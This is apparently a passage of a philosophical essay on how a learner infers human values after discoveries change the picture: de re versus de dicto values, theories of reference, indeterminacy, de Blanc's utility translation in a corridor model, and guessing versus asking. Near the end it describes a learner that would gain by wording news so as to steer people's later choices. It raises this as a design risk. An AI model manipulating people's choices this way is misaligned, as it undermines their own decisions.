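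These tests also sort the readings of a sentence, which can be ambiguous even when the speaker's value isn't. "I want to marry the prettiest girl in the county" has two readings, but if Jamal loves Leila, what he wants is not ambiguous. "I want to marry Leila" sounds clear, but a man who wants status will say it too, and so will a man who has never worked out what he wants. Even if he adds "because she's the prettiest," her looks may be a condition of his wanting her or only what first drew him to her.

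Some phrases help distinguish the two readings. Suppose 30% of people with de dicto values add something like "whoever she turns out to be", and only 2% of people with de re values do. An observer who hears the phrase should multiply the odds of the de dicto reading over the de re one by 15. If the phrase is missing, the odds of the de re reading rise by a factor of only 1.4 (0.98 ÷ 0.7). But people seldom add such a phrase unless they have considered that they might have the wrong girl.

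### Wanting the Zinfandel without knowing it

Another person can know what someone wants better than he does himself. *Two Ways to Want?* (Jerzak 2018) describes a shopper who has to bring wine to a dinner party. All wines taste fine to him, and he only wants to buy the one his friends will enjoy most. He has narrowed the choice to a Zinfandel and a Sauvignon Blanc, but he doesn't know that his friends prefer the Zinfandel. Someone who does know can naturally say, "He doesn't know it, but he wants the Zinfandel."

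If the friends' tastes changed while he stood in the aisle, it would become natural to say he wants the Sauvignon Blanc, although nothing in his mind had changed. Beliefs don't work like this, since it would be false to say he believes the Zinfandel is the wine to get.

It also sounds fine to say that he doesn't want the Zinfandel yet but will once he learns what his friends like. Jerzak therefore distinguishes two uses of "wants". The *predictive* use explains and forecasts what people do, given their own beliefs. The *advisory* use draws on information the person may lack, as when a subway worker tells a passenger which train she wants.

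Standard theories of "wants" were built for predictive uses. On one of them, a person wants *A* if *A* has a higher expected utility than its absence, by her own utilities and her own credences. The shopper has no idea which wine will please his friends, so this theory doesn't imply that he wants the Zinfandel. Jerzak keeps the person's utilities but takes the probabilities from the information available in the conversation. If *g(w)* is the person's utility for state *w*, and *p* is the probability according to that information, the person wants *A* when

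*Σ p(w | A) g(w) > Σ p(w | not A) g(w)*

If the information leaves several probability functions open, the inequality must hold for all of them.

A simpler proposal is that people want, in the advisory sense, whatever they would choose if they knew everything. Jerzak rejects it with a case about fire insurance. Suppose a policy costs 3 and a fire would cost an uninsured owner 100. The owner thinks the chance of a fire is 2%, so he expects to lose 2 without the policy and turns it down. His neighbor has heard that arsonists are in town and puts the chance at 10%, which raises the expected loss to 10. She tells him that he actually wants the policy, and this seems both true and good advice. But she also thinks there is a 90% chance that the house won't burn, in which case he would turn the policy down if he knew everything. Under the simpler proposal, she would be telling him something she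 thought was probably false.

Jerzak thinks "wants" has only one meaning, the advisory one. Where the two uses conflict, he thinks the predictive report is literally false, and that we accept it because it describes the world from the person's point of view. Detectives who have secretly moved a thief's treasure might similarly explain his digging by saying, "He knows that the treasure is buried there." If this account fails, Jerzak would instead hold that the word has two meanings. The choice between these views may depend on other languages, because his informal surveys suggest that the advisory use is hard or impossible to hear in German, Spanish and French. English may be unusual because "want" once meant "lack", as in "the soup wants salt".

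An observer who knows about the door could say of the agent in cell 4, "It doesn't know it, but it wants cell 5." That statement is true if the agent's value is de dicto and false if it is de re, but the observer would have to know the agent's utilities to tell which kind of value it has. In the wine case we know the shopper's utilities because he tells us he cares only about his friends' enjoyment.

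The way people talk about their past wants is more useful. If the shopper brings the Sauvignon Blanc and sees that his friends are disappointed, he will naturally say that it wasn't the wine he wanted. It would be odd for him to say that he had wanted it and then changed his mind. An agent that walks to cell 5 might say "So that wasn't the cell I wanted" or "I wanted that cell, but now I want this one." The first remark suggests interpretation and the second suggests a change of value, a difference that later choices alone couldn't reveal. But participants in the choice blindness experiments sincerely gave false accounts of what they had chosen minutes earlier, so the reliability of such remarks depends on the speaker's memory.

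People say what someone wants both to explain or predict his behavior and to help him, and a machine that learns from such reports has to allow for both uses. If it treats every report as a prediction, then when it is told that the shopper wants the Zinfandel and he buys the Sauvignon Blanc, it will conclude that the speaker was wrong or that the shopper is erratic. If it treats every report as advice, then when a bystander explains that the shopper is reaching for the top shelf because he wants the Sauvignon Blanc, it will hand him a bottle that his friends will hate. To interpret a report, the machine needs information about what the speaker knew and whether she was explaining the shopper's behavior or trying to help him.

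When people talk about their own present wants, the two uses normally coincide, because speakers have only their own information to go on. The statement "I want to be in cell 4" therefore adds little to what the agent's choices already show.

### What a report leaves out

Reports of wants are often incomplete as well. *Specifying Desires* (Fara 2012) gives the example of Fiona, who wants to catch a fish. She wants an edible fish big enough for a meal, so catching a poisoned minnow wouldn't satisfy her, even though a minnow is a fish. It is still true that she wants to catch a fish. Similarly, Millie wants milk, but spoiled milk wouldn't satisfy her.

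Fara argues that this is a problem for anyone who extends the standard accounts of belief reports to desires. On those accounts, a report is true only if the words after "believes that" give the exact content of one of the person's beliefs. Some versions add that the person must grasp this content in a particular way, but that doesn't help with Fiona, whose desire has more specific content than the report gives.

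A defender of the standard accounts can reply that Fiona has more than one desire, so it is a mistake to speak of "her desire". A ball that spins at exactly 100 revolutions a minute also spins at between 90 and 110, and both descriptions can pick out something that is happening. Similarly, Fiona may have a general desire to catch a fish, which the report specifies exactly, and a narrower desire to catch an edible one.

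This dispute matters for the theory of meaning, but someone who has to bring Fiona a fish faces the same difficulty on both views, because "a fish" doesn't rule out minnows. Similarly, "I want to stand at the right end" may be short for "at the right end, wherever that is" or for "here, at the right end". People leave out conditions they expect listeners to take for granted, and they can't state conditions they have never thought of. This is another reason to treat a description as only weak evidence of a de dicto value.

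### Nouns that might follow the thing

The nouns people use might still be evidence of what happens to a value after a discovery. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (Devitt and Porter, 2021) sets out two main theories of how words such as "tiger" and "water" refer. On a *description theory*, a word refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. On a *causal-historical theory*, people first attach the word to particular samples, and later speakers inherit its reference, even if their beliefs about the samples are wrong. Kripke imagined discovering that an optical illusion had fooled everyone, and that tigers have three legs and no stripes. He thought "tiger" would still refer to those animals.

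If "warmth" works as Kripke thought "tiger" does, someone who says she values warmth may be talking about the same thing before and after physicists explain what warmth is. If the word instead works like a description, it may turn out to refer to nothing.

Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon argue in *Ambiguous Reference* (2016) that both theories are right some of the time, because the conversation can shift a kind term from one reading to the other. They also concede that speakers may not intend either reading. Devitt and Porter quote them as saying that the two readings normally work in "harmony", as in "There is water in the Hoover dam", which is true on both. Ordinary speech, like ordinary choices, therefore usually doesn't distinguish between the two readings.

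To separate causal-historical theories of reference from description theories, Devitt and Porter adapted a story used by Nichols and colleagues. In the story, medieval biologists described "catoblepas", bull-like animals with scaly backs, poisonous breath and heads so heavy that they always hung down. No animal fits this description, but historians discover that the biologists had seen wildebeests and misunderstood what they saw. Catoblepas are real on a causal-historical theory, because they are wildebeests, but on a description theory they never existed.

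Devitt and Porter asked 80 people what textbooks should say about catoblepas. Of the 53 who gave a clear answer, 30 treated them as real animals and 23 as nonexistent. The researchers then showed other participants one of two statements and asked whether it was true. Of the 38 who read that catoblepas were real animals that people had falsely described, 34 agreed, as did 33 of the 40 who read that catoblepas did not really exist. Both groups rated their confidence above 8 out of 10 on average. When 62 more people judged both statements, half contradicted themselves, nearly always by accepting both.

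Devitt and Porter had hoped to confirm the causal-historical theory, but they conclude that some kind terms probably work one way and some the other, while others are ambiguous or mix the two. They also blame the test, because nobody can be competent with a word they have just met in a fantastical story. The complaint is reasonable, but people who have just made a discovery are in a similar position. A villager who learns that the "witch" next door has no magic is using a familiar word in a case it never had to cover. If an observer asks him, "So she wasn't really a witch?", his agreement may come more from the question than from what he meant before.

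### Is the liquid on Twin Earth water?

Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2017), in *Water is and is not H2O*, used familiar words. Some of their 600 participants read about the water-like liquid on Putnam's Twin Earth, and others read similar stories about gold or tigers. They could answer that the stuff was water, that it wasn't, or that it was water in one sense but ultimately, in another sense, not truly water at all. Among people who passed two comprehension checks, the answers were:

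| Story | Yes in one sense, no in another | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tigers | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |

When the liquid didn't look like water either, 81% said that it wasn't water.

The setting also changed people's answers. Tobia and colleagues told some of another 456 participants that a university had to provide students with water for a science test, and others that a town required approval for home pools of water. Those told about the town's rule were more willing to count the Twin Earth liquid as water. Similarly, people were more willing to count genetically modified salmon as salmon at a farmers' market than in a laboratory, both in an online sample and among 193 graduate students at elite universities.

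But other experiments suggest that natural kind terms may not be ambiguous. *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) reports a study in which 600 participants read about newly discovered samples that looked just like a familiar kind but differed in deep structure. Three sets of questions failed to confirm that the words are ambiguous, and the answers were consistent with deep structure being the only criterion for belonging to the kind. In an earlier experiment that Devitt and Porter describe, participants could answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no", and only 17% did. Tobia and colleagues' mixed answer was longer and invited people to think about "what it really means to be water", which may have made it more attractive.

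What people mean by a word also depends on their expertise. *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* (Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues, 2025) compared Italian chemists with laypeople in five experiments. Chemical composition played a larger part in the chemists' idea of water, although even they only partly equated water with H₂O. An observer therefore can't tell from a dictionary whether a person applies a word according to a thing's deep structure.

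People also disagree about whom proper names refer to, even though a name doesn't describe anything. Hansen (2015), in *Experimental Philosophy of Language*, reviews a study based on a story of Kripke's in which a man called Gödel steals a famous theorem from its real discoverer. Participants had to decide whom a speaker means by "Gödel" if all he has heard is that Gödel discovered the theorem. Of the Western participants, 58% chose the thief, compared with 29% of the East Asian participants. Critics object that the question is ambiguous, because the person a speaker has in mind can differ from the person his words refer to. Jamal knows Leila personally, so the result hardly applies to him, but it might apply to someone who says he wants to meet Gödel.

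### Jade and phlogiston

Even if we knew what a word referred to, we couldn't conclude from that alone that its user cares about that thing. The history of two words shows how much a word's referent can differ from what its users value.

Chinese carvers had worked nephrite for thousands of years when jadeite, a similar-looking stone from Burma, became popular in the eighteenth century. In 1863, the French mineralogist Alexis Damour showed that the two are different minerals. English speakers still call both stones "jade", although many people value them very differently. Buyers will pay far more for the finest green jadeite than for most nephrite.

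"Phlogiston" had the opposite fate. Eighteenth-century chemists used the word for a substance they thought burning things released. In the 1770s, Joseph Priestley produced a gas in which candles burned unusually well and named it "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it lacked phlogiston. He breathed some, enjoyed how light his chest felt, and wondered whether it might become a fashionable luxury. Antoine Lavoisier then explained burning without phlogiston and called the gas oxygen. Chemists dropped Priestley's name for it, but anyone who had valued the gas for how it felt to breathe had no reason to stop valuing it.

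The philosopher Philip Kitcher, whose work influenced Nichols and colleagues, argued that Priestley's phrase "dephlogisticated air" referred to oxygen when Priestley was talking about the gas he had breathed, and to nothing when he was talking about whatever remains when phlogiston is removed from air. This makes good sense of what Priestley wrote, but we have to know what he was interested in at the time to decide which he meant on a given occasion. If we use his concerns to interpret the phrase, we can't also use the phrase as independent evidence of his concerns.

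Mallon, Machery and colleagues criticize "arguments from reference", which draw substantive philosophical conclusions from a theory of how words refer. One such argument is that people who value water value H₂O because "water" refers to H₂O. A thirsty person would be just as happy with Putnam's hypothetical substance XYZ if it quenched thirst equally well, but a chemist who wanted a sample of water for an experiment would not. The two could use the word "water" in the same way and still care about different things.

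Sometimes there may be no definite answer about what a word refers to either. Papineau (1996) thinks that if scientists found nothing in our heads with the causal structure we expect beliefs to have, it would be indeterminate whether this showed that there are no beliefs. He also reports a more radical doubt from the philosopher Stephen Stich, who questions whether the kind of reference our intuitions pick out is especially important. Stich's doubt seems right, at least for values. A woman who cares about having true beliefs could reasonably wonder whether to keep caring after such a discovery, and settling what "belief" refers to wouldn't help her decide.

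### Whether alignment needs language

Despite these problems, language can still be useful to a machine that learns values. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that it is indispensable. He treats a machine acting for a person as what economists call a principal–agent problem, in which one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent). This kind of problem can arise even when both parties want the same thing. Suppose the principal thinks of a number, and both win a prize if the agent guesses it. The agent will probably fail because it doesn't know the number.

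If a principal and an agent had all the same information, the principal could in theory write a contract that made even a selfish agent do exactly what the principal wanted. LaCroix infers that the basic problem is unequal information. Complex tasks require people to convey complex information, and only language is flexible enough for that, because speakers can combine a limited number of words into unlimited messages. He concludes that language is necessary but not sufficient for robust alignment.

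He considers whether inverse reinforcement learning might be an exception, since actions also convey information. He objects that many reward functions fit the same behavior, that people don't behave optimally, and that asking people what they want is much faster than watching them. In high-stakes cases, there may be no time to watch them.

The corridor supports part of this argument. Before the discovery, the agent's walking can't show which cell it wants. A contract can, but someone has to describe what the contract would do in a case that hasn't arisen. Words such as "if" and "whichever" make this easy, but a picture of a five-cell corridor might also work. Some way of representing unrealized cases therefore seems necessary, though it needn't be a full language. Once the door is open, the observer can learn a good deal without words or pictures.

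LaCroix's argument is weaker where neither party has the information. In the guessing game, the principal knows the number and only has to tell the agent, but someone who has never thought of a fifth cell may have no answer to pass on. The ideal contract has the same weakness, because the principal can't write a clause for a possibility neither party has imagined, except in general terms such as "if I turn out to be wrong about this". People can use language to share what they know about their values, but they may have to work out the rest after somebody raises the question.

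### What a language model could recover

In 2024, LaCroix doubted that language models would help, because he thought they learn the form of language without its meaning. But he allowed that a merely functional understanding of language might be enough to solve some alignment problems. To distinguish de re from de dicto values, a model with that kind of understanding would need to recognize when a report of a belief or want has two readings, and work out which one the speaker intends.

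*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) helps to explain why this is difficult by proving that the meanings of some expressions depend on context. Lois Lane believes that Superman is a hero but doesn't believe that Clark Kent is, although they are the same man. If every expression had a fixed meaning, and the meaning of a sentence depended only on its parts and how they combine, two names with the same meaning would be interchangeable everywhere, including after "Lois believes". They aren't, so a model that learns from text has to work out how context affects meaning.

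A correct answer may also come from memory. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) tests language models on G. E. Moore's puzzle about sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe it", which could be true but would be absurd to assert. The models ranked such sentences between coherent ones and contradictions, which is roughly where they belong. However, their written reasoning showed them applying or reinterpreting a rule they remembered about the puzzle, and the study concludes that they weren't reasoning about the speaker. A model could likewise sort the examples of Quine's sloop and Lois Lane correctly because philosophers have written so much about them.

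New stories would make a better test. Suppose two men each say, "I want to rent the last cottage on the lane." One spent his childhood summers in that cottage, and the other hates hearing cars go past. Then they learn that the lane has one more cottage around the bend. A model that interprets both men correctly should predict that the first will still want the same cottage and the second will want the one around the bend. It should also be able to identify the facts about the men that led to this prediction.

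A model that did well on many such stories could save people trouble by noticing when an instruction had two readings and using the reasons they had given to choose between them. But it would be relying on those reasons, the childhood summers and the noise of the cars, because the men used exactly the same sentence. If a third man said the same thing and gave no reason, the model could only guess from what people like him usually mean. That guess might be good, but like the inference from Jamal's bedside visits, it would be least reliable for unusual people.

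## Whether there is always a fact to find, and how a learner can act without one

The third man gave no reason for wanting the last cottage on the lane. He may have a definite value that he didn't mention, in which case the model's guess is either right or wrong. But perhaps he has never thought about a cottage around the bend, and nothing in his memories, habits or feelings favors it over the one he has seen. In that case neither reading of his value is right yet, so the guess is neither right nor wrong.

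Philosophers call this second situation *indeterminacy*. It is easy to mistake for ignorance because the observer faces a tie in both cases. Hartry Field's *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* illustrates the difference with examples from physics. We may never be able to check certain details of the inside of a black hole, but there are still facts about them. Lorentz and Einstein agreed that no measurement could show whether two distant events happen at the same time in an absolute sense, but Lorentz still thought there was a fact about this, which Einstein denied.

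### Rabbits and rabbit parts

The best-known argument for indeterminacy is Quine's argument about translation. A translator meets a man whose language nobody else knows. A rabbit runs past and he says "Gavagai". She points at other rabbits and at an owl, and notes when he agrees that the word applies. Everything she learns this way supports both "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" as translations, because wherever there is a rabbit there are rabbit parts.

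The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that Quine thinks there is no fact about which translation is correct, not just that the fact is hard to discover. Physical facts settle an object's temperature, since someone who knows the average kinetic energy of its molecules knows all there is to know about its temperature. But the physical facts that bear on meaning are the man's dispositions to agree and disagree, and these fit both translations, so Quine infers that nothing makes one of them the correct one.

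A working translator will still write "rabbit". *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes Quine as saying that she is following an unspoken maxim that a short expression probably refers to a lasting, fairly uniform thing that moves as a whole against its background. He thinks the choice has no objective basis. A helper could adopt a similar maxim for values, such as that people love particular people but want whichever tool does the job. This maxim might have better support, because the helper could check it against what other people did after similar discoveries. The translator has no such check, because she will never see a rabbit without its parts.

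The corridor also differs from Quine's example because the door can open, and the agent must then stay or go. Quine counts dispositions as facts even if nobody knows them. By his standard, the agent's value is determinate if the agent would choose the same cell however it learned about the door. If it would go through when the space beyond is described as "the rest of the corridor" but stay when the same space is described as "the room next door", the standard doesn't select either reading. Quine's argument therefore suggests a way to test whether the agent's value is indeterminate, but it doesn't show that it is.

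Quine's student Donald Davidson thought that rival interpretations were mostly harmless, like the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. For example, we could take "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to be true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" would still be true. While the door is shut, "it wants cell 4" and "it wants the rightmost cell" are similarly harmless. They stop being harmless when the door opens, because the learner's choice of cell then depends on which interpretation it accepts.

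### Newton's word "mass"

Field's own example is closer to the corridor. He argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that Newton's word "mass" did not definitely refer to either of two quantities that physicists later distinguished. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his view, the word partially referred to both. *Proper mass* does not depend on a body's speed. *Relativistic mass* is the proper mass divided by √(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *v* is the body's speed and *c* the speed of light. At 300 meters per second the two differ by about one part in two trillion, but at 60% of the speed of light relativistic mass is 25% larger.

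Newton believed that a body's mass doesn't depend on its speed, which is true only of proper mass. He also believed that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass. Each candidate for what he meant by "mass" fits only one of these beliefs, and he had no reason to rank one candidate above the other.

Field later made the same point about people before Newton, who did not distinguish mass from weight. A 10-kilogram rock on the Moon has twice the mass of a 5-kilogram rock on Earth but only about a third of its weight. Field thinks there is no fact about whether the Moon rock is "heavier" in their sense. But if one rock has both more mass and more weight than another, it is definitely heavier. Field doesn't conclude that their word referred to nothing, because then nobody before Newton could have truly said that one thing was heavier than another.

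A value could be indeterminate in the same limited way. In the closed corridor, the agent definitely prefers cell 4 to cell 3. When the door opens, cell 4 is still where the agent has always stood, but the corridor now ends at cell 5. If the agent had never distinguished its usual place from the end of the corridor, there may be no fact about which one it wanted.

An agent with an indeterminate value has no definite bonus at which it switches cells until something settles what it values, unlike an agent with mixed motives, which has both a definite value and a definite threshold.

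*Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (Norton, 2017) explains why some discoveries leave less room for doubt. If a bag of 5-gram coins weighs 51 grams, we conclude that it holds ten coins, because it can't hold 10.2. Similarly, a word can keep referring to the same thing despite errors in people's beliefs about it if nothing else fits those beliefs better. Heat seems an easy case, perhaps because kinetic energy was the only thing in the fireplace that came close to fitting what people had believed about warmth. The corridor is more like a bag that weighs 52.5 grams, which is equally close to ten coins and to eleven.

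A rational agent can have gaps of this kind. Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argues that an agent needs preferences only about events it can think of, not a utility for every complete state of the world, as in the standard picture. An event's value must equal the probability-weighted average of the values of the more specific events it divides into. Suppose "I am in cell 4" is worth 1 to the agent, which then thinks for the first time that the cell might have a door and gives this a probability of 0.02. If cell 4 is worth 1 with or without a door, the average stays at 1. If it is worth 1 without a door and nothing with one, the average falls to 0.98. Both sets of values are coherent, so coherence alone doesn't determine how the agent should fill the gap. A reviewer of the essay similarly objects that the framework only hints at how to handle changes of ontology, because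 it doesn't specify the language of the events or how observations change their values.

### Lewis's answer

David Lewis was more optimistic that the facts about a person can select one interpretation. He imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis required the interpretation to satisfy six principles:

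- *Charity*: Karl believes and wants what he ought to, given his circumstances.
- *Rationalization*: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- *Truthfulness*: he is willing to assert only what he thinks very probably true.
- *Generativity*: his words have simple meanings that combine systematically.
- *Manifestation*: his attitudes tend to show in his behavior.
- *The triangle principle*: what he means stays the same whichever language the interpreter uses to describe it.

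Lewis doubted that two radically different interpretations could satisfy all six principles perfectly. If somebody found such a pair, he would conclude that the list was missing a principle. But he accepted that interpretations with smaller differences could fit equally well. He thought "gavagai" could apply either to rabbits or to brief time-slices of rabbits, and wrote of the tribe, "You can give their language a good grammar of either kind".

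Lewis later added that some properties are more *natural* than others and therefore better candidates for what people mean. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and the date is before some time *t*, or if it is blue and the date is later. Before *t*, everything we call "green" is also grue. Lewis says that we mean green, because green things resemble one another in a way that grue things don't.

In the corridor, naturalness rules out many strange hypotheses. One is that the agent wants cell 4 until the door opens and cell 2 from then on, which its past choices alone can't rule out. But "this cell" and "the rightmost cell" are both ordinary things to want, so naturalness doesn't decide between them, and as before, rationality and simplicity don't either.

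The principle of charity might favor one reading in cases that people care more about. An interpreter who thinks a mother ought to love the child she has raised will take her value to be de re. But interpreters generally think others ought to want what they themselves want, so an interpreter who cared more about ancestry would take her value to be de dicto, given the same facts.

Lewis could reply that we haven't found the missing principle yet. But before accepting a new one, we would need some reason to think that it tracks what people want and doesn't merely break the tie. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks there may be no such principle to find. For him, beliefs and desires are whatever we have to attribute to someone to predict their behavior, and two attributions can tie for best. He allows that one of them sometimes proves better in the end, but warns us not to count on it.

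### Looking inside the agent

Lewis's interpreter may use facts about Karl's brain as well as his behavior, so something inside an agent might settle which values it has when its behavior doesn't. The forum poster who worried about the robot and the cookie suggested one possibility, a record of why the agent holds each belief and value. The poster argued that a mind has to keep such a record, at least for a time, because otherwise it can't sensibly reconsider a value or tell whether two beliefs that support the same conclusion are independent. Two agents that behave alike could then have different records. One might value cell 4 "because it is the right end", and the other "because I have always stood here".

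Such records would be good evidence if the agent's values depended on them. People in the choice blindness experiments gave sincere reasons for choices they hadn't made, and a machine could also store reasons that don't affect its values. An engineer could test a record by altering it and watching whether the agent still heads for cell 4. Even a record that affects the agent's values can be ambiguous, because the agent may have first gone to cell 4 for its position and then come to value the cell itself.

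De Blanc's agent has no such record. Its goal consists only of a list of four utilities, and the last one could equally refer to cell 4 or to the right end. An engineer could read all of the agent's code without learning which is meant, unless the code also contains a rule for extending the list. I think this is the clearest case of indeterminacy in the corridor, because the engineer isn't missing any information.

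Engineers can also try to read a neural network's goals with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to recognize a feature of the network's internal activity. To teach it to distinguish "wants cell 4" from "wants the right end", they would need labeled examples of each. In a four-cell corridor, where cell 4 is the right end, a probe that detects one could equally be detecting the other. Friedl and colleagues' result about ambiguous training raises the same difficulty. The engineers could collect better examples from agents that have lived in corridors of several lengths, but those agents' behavior would already have shown what they wanted.

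If the agent is software, an engineer can also copy it and open the door for the copies. One copy could hear about "the rest of the corridor", another about "the room next door", and a third could find the door by itself. Ten copies let the engineer observe ten first reactions to the same discovery, whereas a person can have only one. If all ten walk to cell 5, the agent has a stable disposition to do so. If five go and five stay, depending on what they heard, the agent probably had no settled value about the door. Even a stable disposition doesn't show whether the copies interpreted an old value or all formed the same new one. On Quine's view, there is no further fact to find beyond the disposition.

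### Matching new states to old ones

A learner may have to act before anyone settles these questions. De Blanc offers a method for translating a utility function into a new ontology without asking what the agent really valued. He looks for a function φ that maps each state in the new model to a probability distribution over states in the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by those probabilities.

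To choose φ, he also needs a second function that translates old states into new ones. A good pair of functions lets us use either model to reproduce the other's predictions. Suppose the agent is in some cell of the new model and steps left. We can predict the result directly, or we can translate the cell into the old model, take the step there, and translate the result back. The two predictions should agree as closely as possible, and so should predictions about what the agent will see. De Blanc measures each disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. He adds up the divergences in both directions and searches for the pair of functions with the smallest total.

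He tested the method on the corridor that turns out to have five cells. The program started from random values and improved them step by step. It found several solutions that no small change would improve, and the best of ten runs gave this translation:

| Cell in the new model | Corresponding cell in the old model | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 |
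| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

All the utility goes to the right end. De Blanc adds that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the ends, but the middle cell of the new corridor maps back to itself only 28% of the time.

The method matches states by their roles in the two models. In the old model, cell 4 is where the agent sees a right end and stays put if it pushes right, and only cell 5 fits that description in the new model. De Blanc requires the translation to ignore the states' labels, so it doesn't matter that both models have a "cell 4".

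The method also doesn't account for where the agent has been, which is the last cell in de Blanc's story but one cell short of the end in the hidden-door version. Once the door is open, both stories have the same old model and the same new model, so the method sends the agent to cell 5 in both. That suits a de re agent in de Blanc's story, but in the hidden-door version it takes a de re agent away from the only cell it wants.

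The method doesn't exactly follow the de dicto reading either. Suppose the agent learns about the door while the door is still shut. The part of the corridor the agent can reach works just as the old model predicted, so the method would presumably match cell 4 to itself and give that cell all the utility. But an agent that wants the rightmost cell would already want to be in cell 5. The method therefore favors whichever cell currently looks and behaves like a right end, which is a third value, different from both the de re and de dicto ones.

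This may be a sensible default, but it doesn't identify what the agent valued before, and de Blanc doesn't claim that it does. He calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models, and suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values. Another default would be to ignore the discovery and choose the plan that looks best in the agent's old model. That isn't neutral either, since in the hidden-door case it means staying in cell 4.

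### Guessing or asking

Suppose a learner has to place the agent in a cell after the door opens. The learner has credence 0.6 that the agent's value is de dicto and 0.4 that it is de re, and the wrong cell is worth 10 less to the agent than the right one. If the learner acts on its best guess, it chooses cell 5 and loses 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average.

The learner could instead ask the agent, which adds a loss of 1. If answers are right 80% of the time, the average loss is 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3, so asking is better. If answers are right 60% of the time, the average loss is 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5, so guessing is better. The two options break even at 70%.

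In the 60% case, the learner gives up 1 to ask a question that can't improve its decision. If the agent answers "cell 5", the learner will choose cell 5, as it was going to anyway. If the agent answers "cell 4", the odds are 0.4 × 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.4, which is even, so the learner still has no reason to switch.

Asking repeatedly isn't necessarily better than asking once. Three independent answers that are each right 80% of the time have a correct majority about 90% of the time. If each question adds 1 to the loss and a wrong majority adds 10, the average loss is 3 + 0.104 × 10 = 4.04, which is higher than the loss from asking once. Answers from the same agent are also rarely independent.

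The stakes may also differ between the two readings. Suppose a hospital can't ask the mother what she wants and has to decide whether she keeps the child she is raising or gets back the child she gave birth to. The hospital's credence is 0.6 that she values whichever child she gave birth to. If she loves the child she has raised, she loses 30 from an exchange. If she values the child she gave birth to, she loses 10 when the children stay where they are. The expected loss is 0.4 × 30 = 12 from exchanging the children and 0.6 × 10 = 6 from leaving them. The hospital should therefore leave them where they are, even though it thinks she more likely values the child she gave birth to. But this calculation needs a common scale. The two readings are separate utility functions with arbitrary units, so somebody has to decide how much a loss on one counts against a loss on the other.

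### If there is nothing to be right about

These calculations depend on one reading being correct. Field offers a way to represent doubt about that. Normally, a person's credences in a claim and in its denial add up to 1. On his proposal, if the claim may be indeterminate, the credence in it should equal the ordinary probability that it is *determinately* true, and the credence in its denial should equal the probability that it is determinately false. The two credences then add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability the person gives to there being no fact of the matter.

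Suppose the learner gives a probability of 0.5 to there being no fact about the agent's value, and otherwise keeps its odds of 60 to 40. Its credence is then 0.3 that the value is de dicto and 0.2 that it is de re. Guessing cell 5 loses an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 through mistakes about a real value. If answers are right 80% of the time when there is a fact, asking also loses 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 2. Any further doubt that there is a fact makes guessing better. A learner that asked questions only to discover existing values would therefore stop asking once it thought the agent's value was probably still unsettled.

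If there is no fact, the original numbers could still be meaningful, but only as forecasts. The 0.6 could be the probability that the agent will choose cell 5 once it knows about the door, and the 10 could be how much it would mind being in the other cell. An answer would count as right if it matched the later choice.

A learner that tried to minimize its losses on this interpretation would have an incentive to word the news in whatever way makes agents easiest to predict, because their later choice may depend on the wording. Suppose 90% of agents choose cell 5 if they hear about "the rest of the corridor". By using that phrase, the learner could cut its average loss from 4 to 1 without serving anyone better. So its designers would have to set the wording separately instead of leaving it to the learner.

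### Leaving the decision to the person

The simplest policy is often to tell the person about the discovery and let them decide. The learner then doesn't need to know which of three cases it is in. If the person had a definite value all along, they can usually apply it better than the learner can, since they now know the relevant facts and can notice their own reactions. If the discovery has changed their value, a helper should normally serve the value they have now. If there was no fact about what they valued, the person who will live with the result has the best claim to settle the matter.

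Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, recommends something similar for scientific words. Chemists might define atoms as the smallest parts of matter that chemical means can separate, as differing from element to element, or as combining in simple whole-number ratios. It doesn't matter which of these belong to the definition as long as the same things satisfy all of them. If a definition turns out to leave the reference open, Papineau thinks we should tighten it, but he sees no need to do this in advance for every word. Similarly, a person doesn't need to decide between cell 4 and the rightmost cell while they are the same place.

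In De Blanc's plan, by contrast, the programmer would translate the utility function into every ontology the agent might adopt and only then turn the agent on, so that it always had an answer ready. This is convenient for a robot that has to act alone, but a helper that did this with a person's values would make decisions the person could have made later with more information.

Even when the person decides, the helper influences the decision by choosing when to tell them the news and how to describe the options. It can describe the cells as evenly as the contracts did and give the person time to change their mind. If it has to act before the person decides, it can choose the option that is easier to undo, such as leaving the agent in cell 4 with the door open.

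Sometimes nobody can ask the person. Jamal may have died before anyone noticed that "my widow" could mean two women. The courts' default rules for such cases work best when people know them beforehand, because anyone who dislikes a default can then write a different clause. A helper could likewise tell people in advance what it will do if they turn out to be wrong about something they value and can't be consulted.
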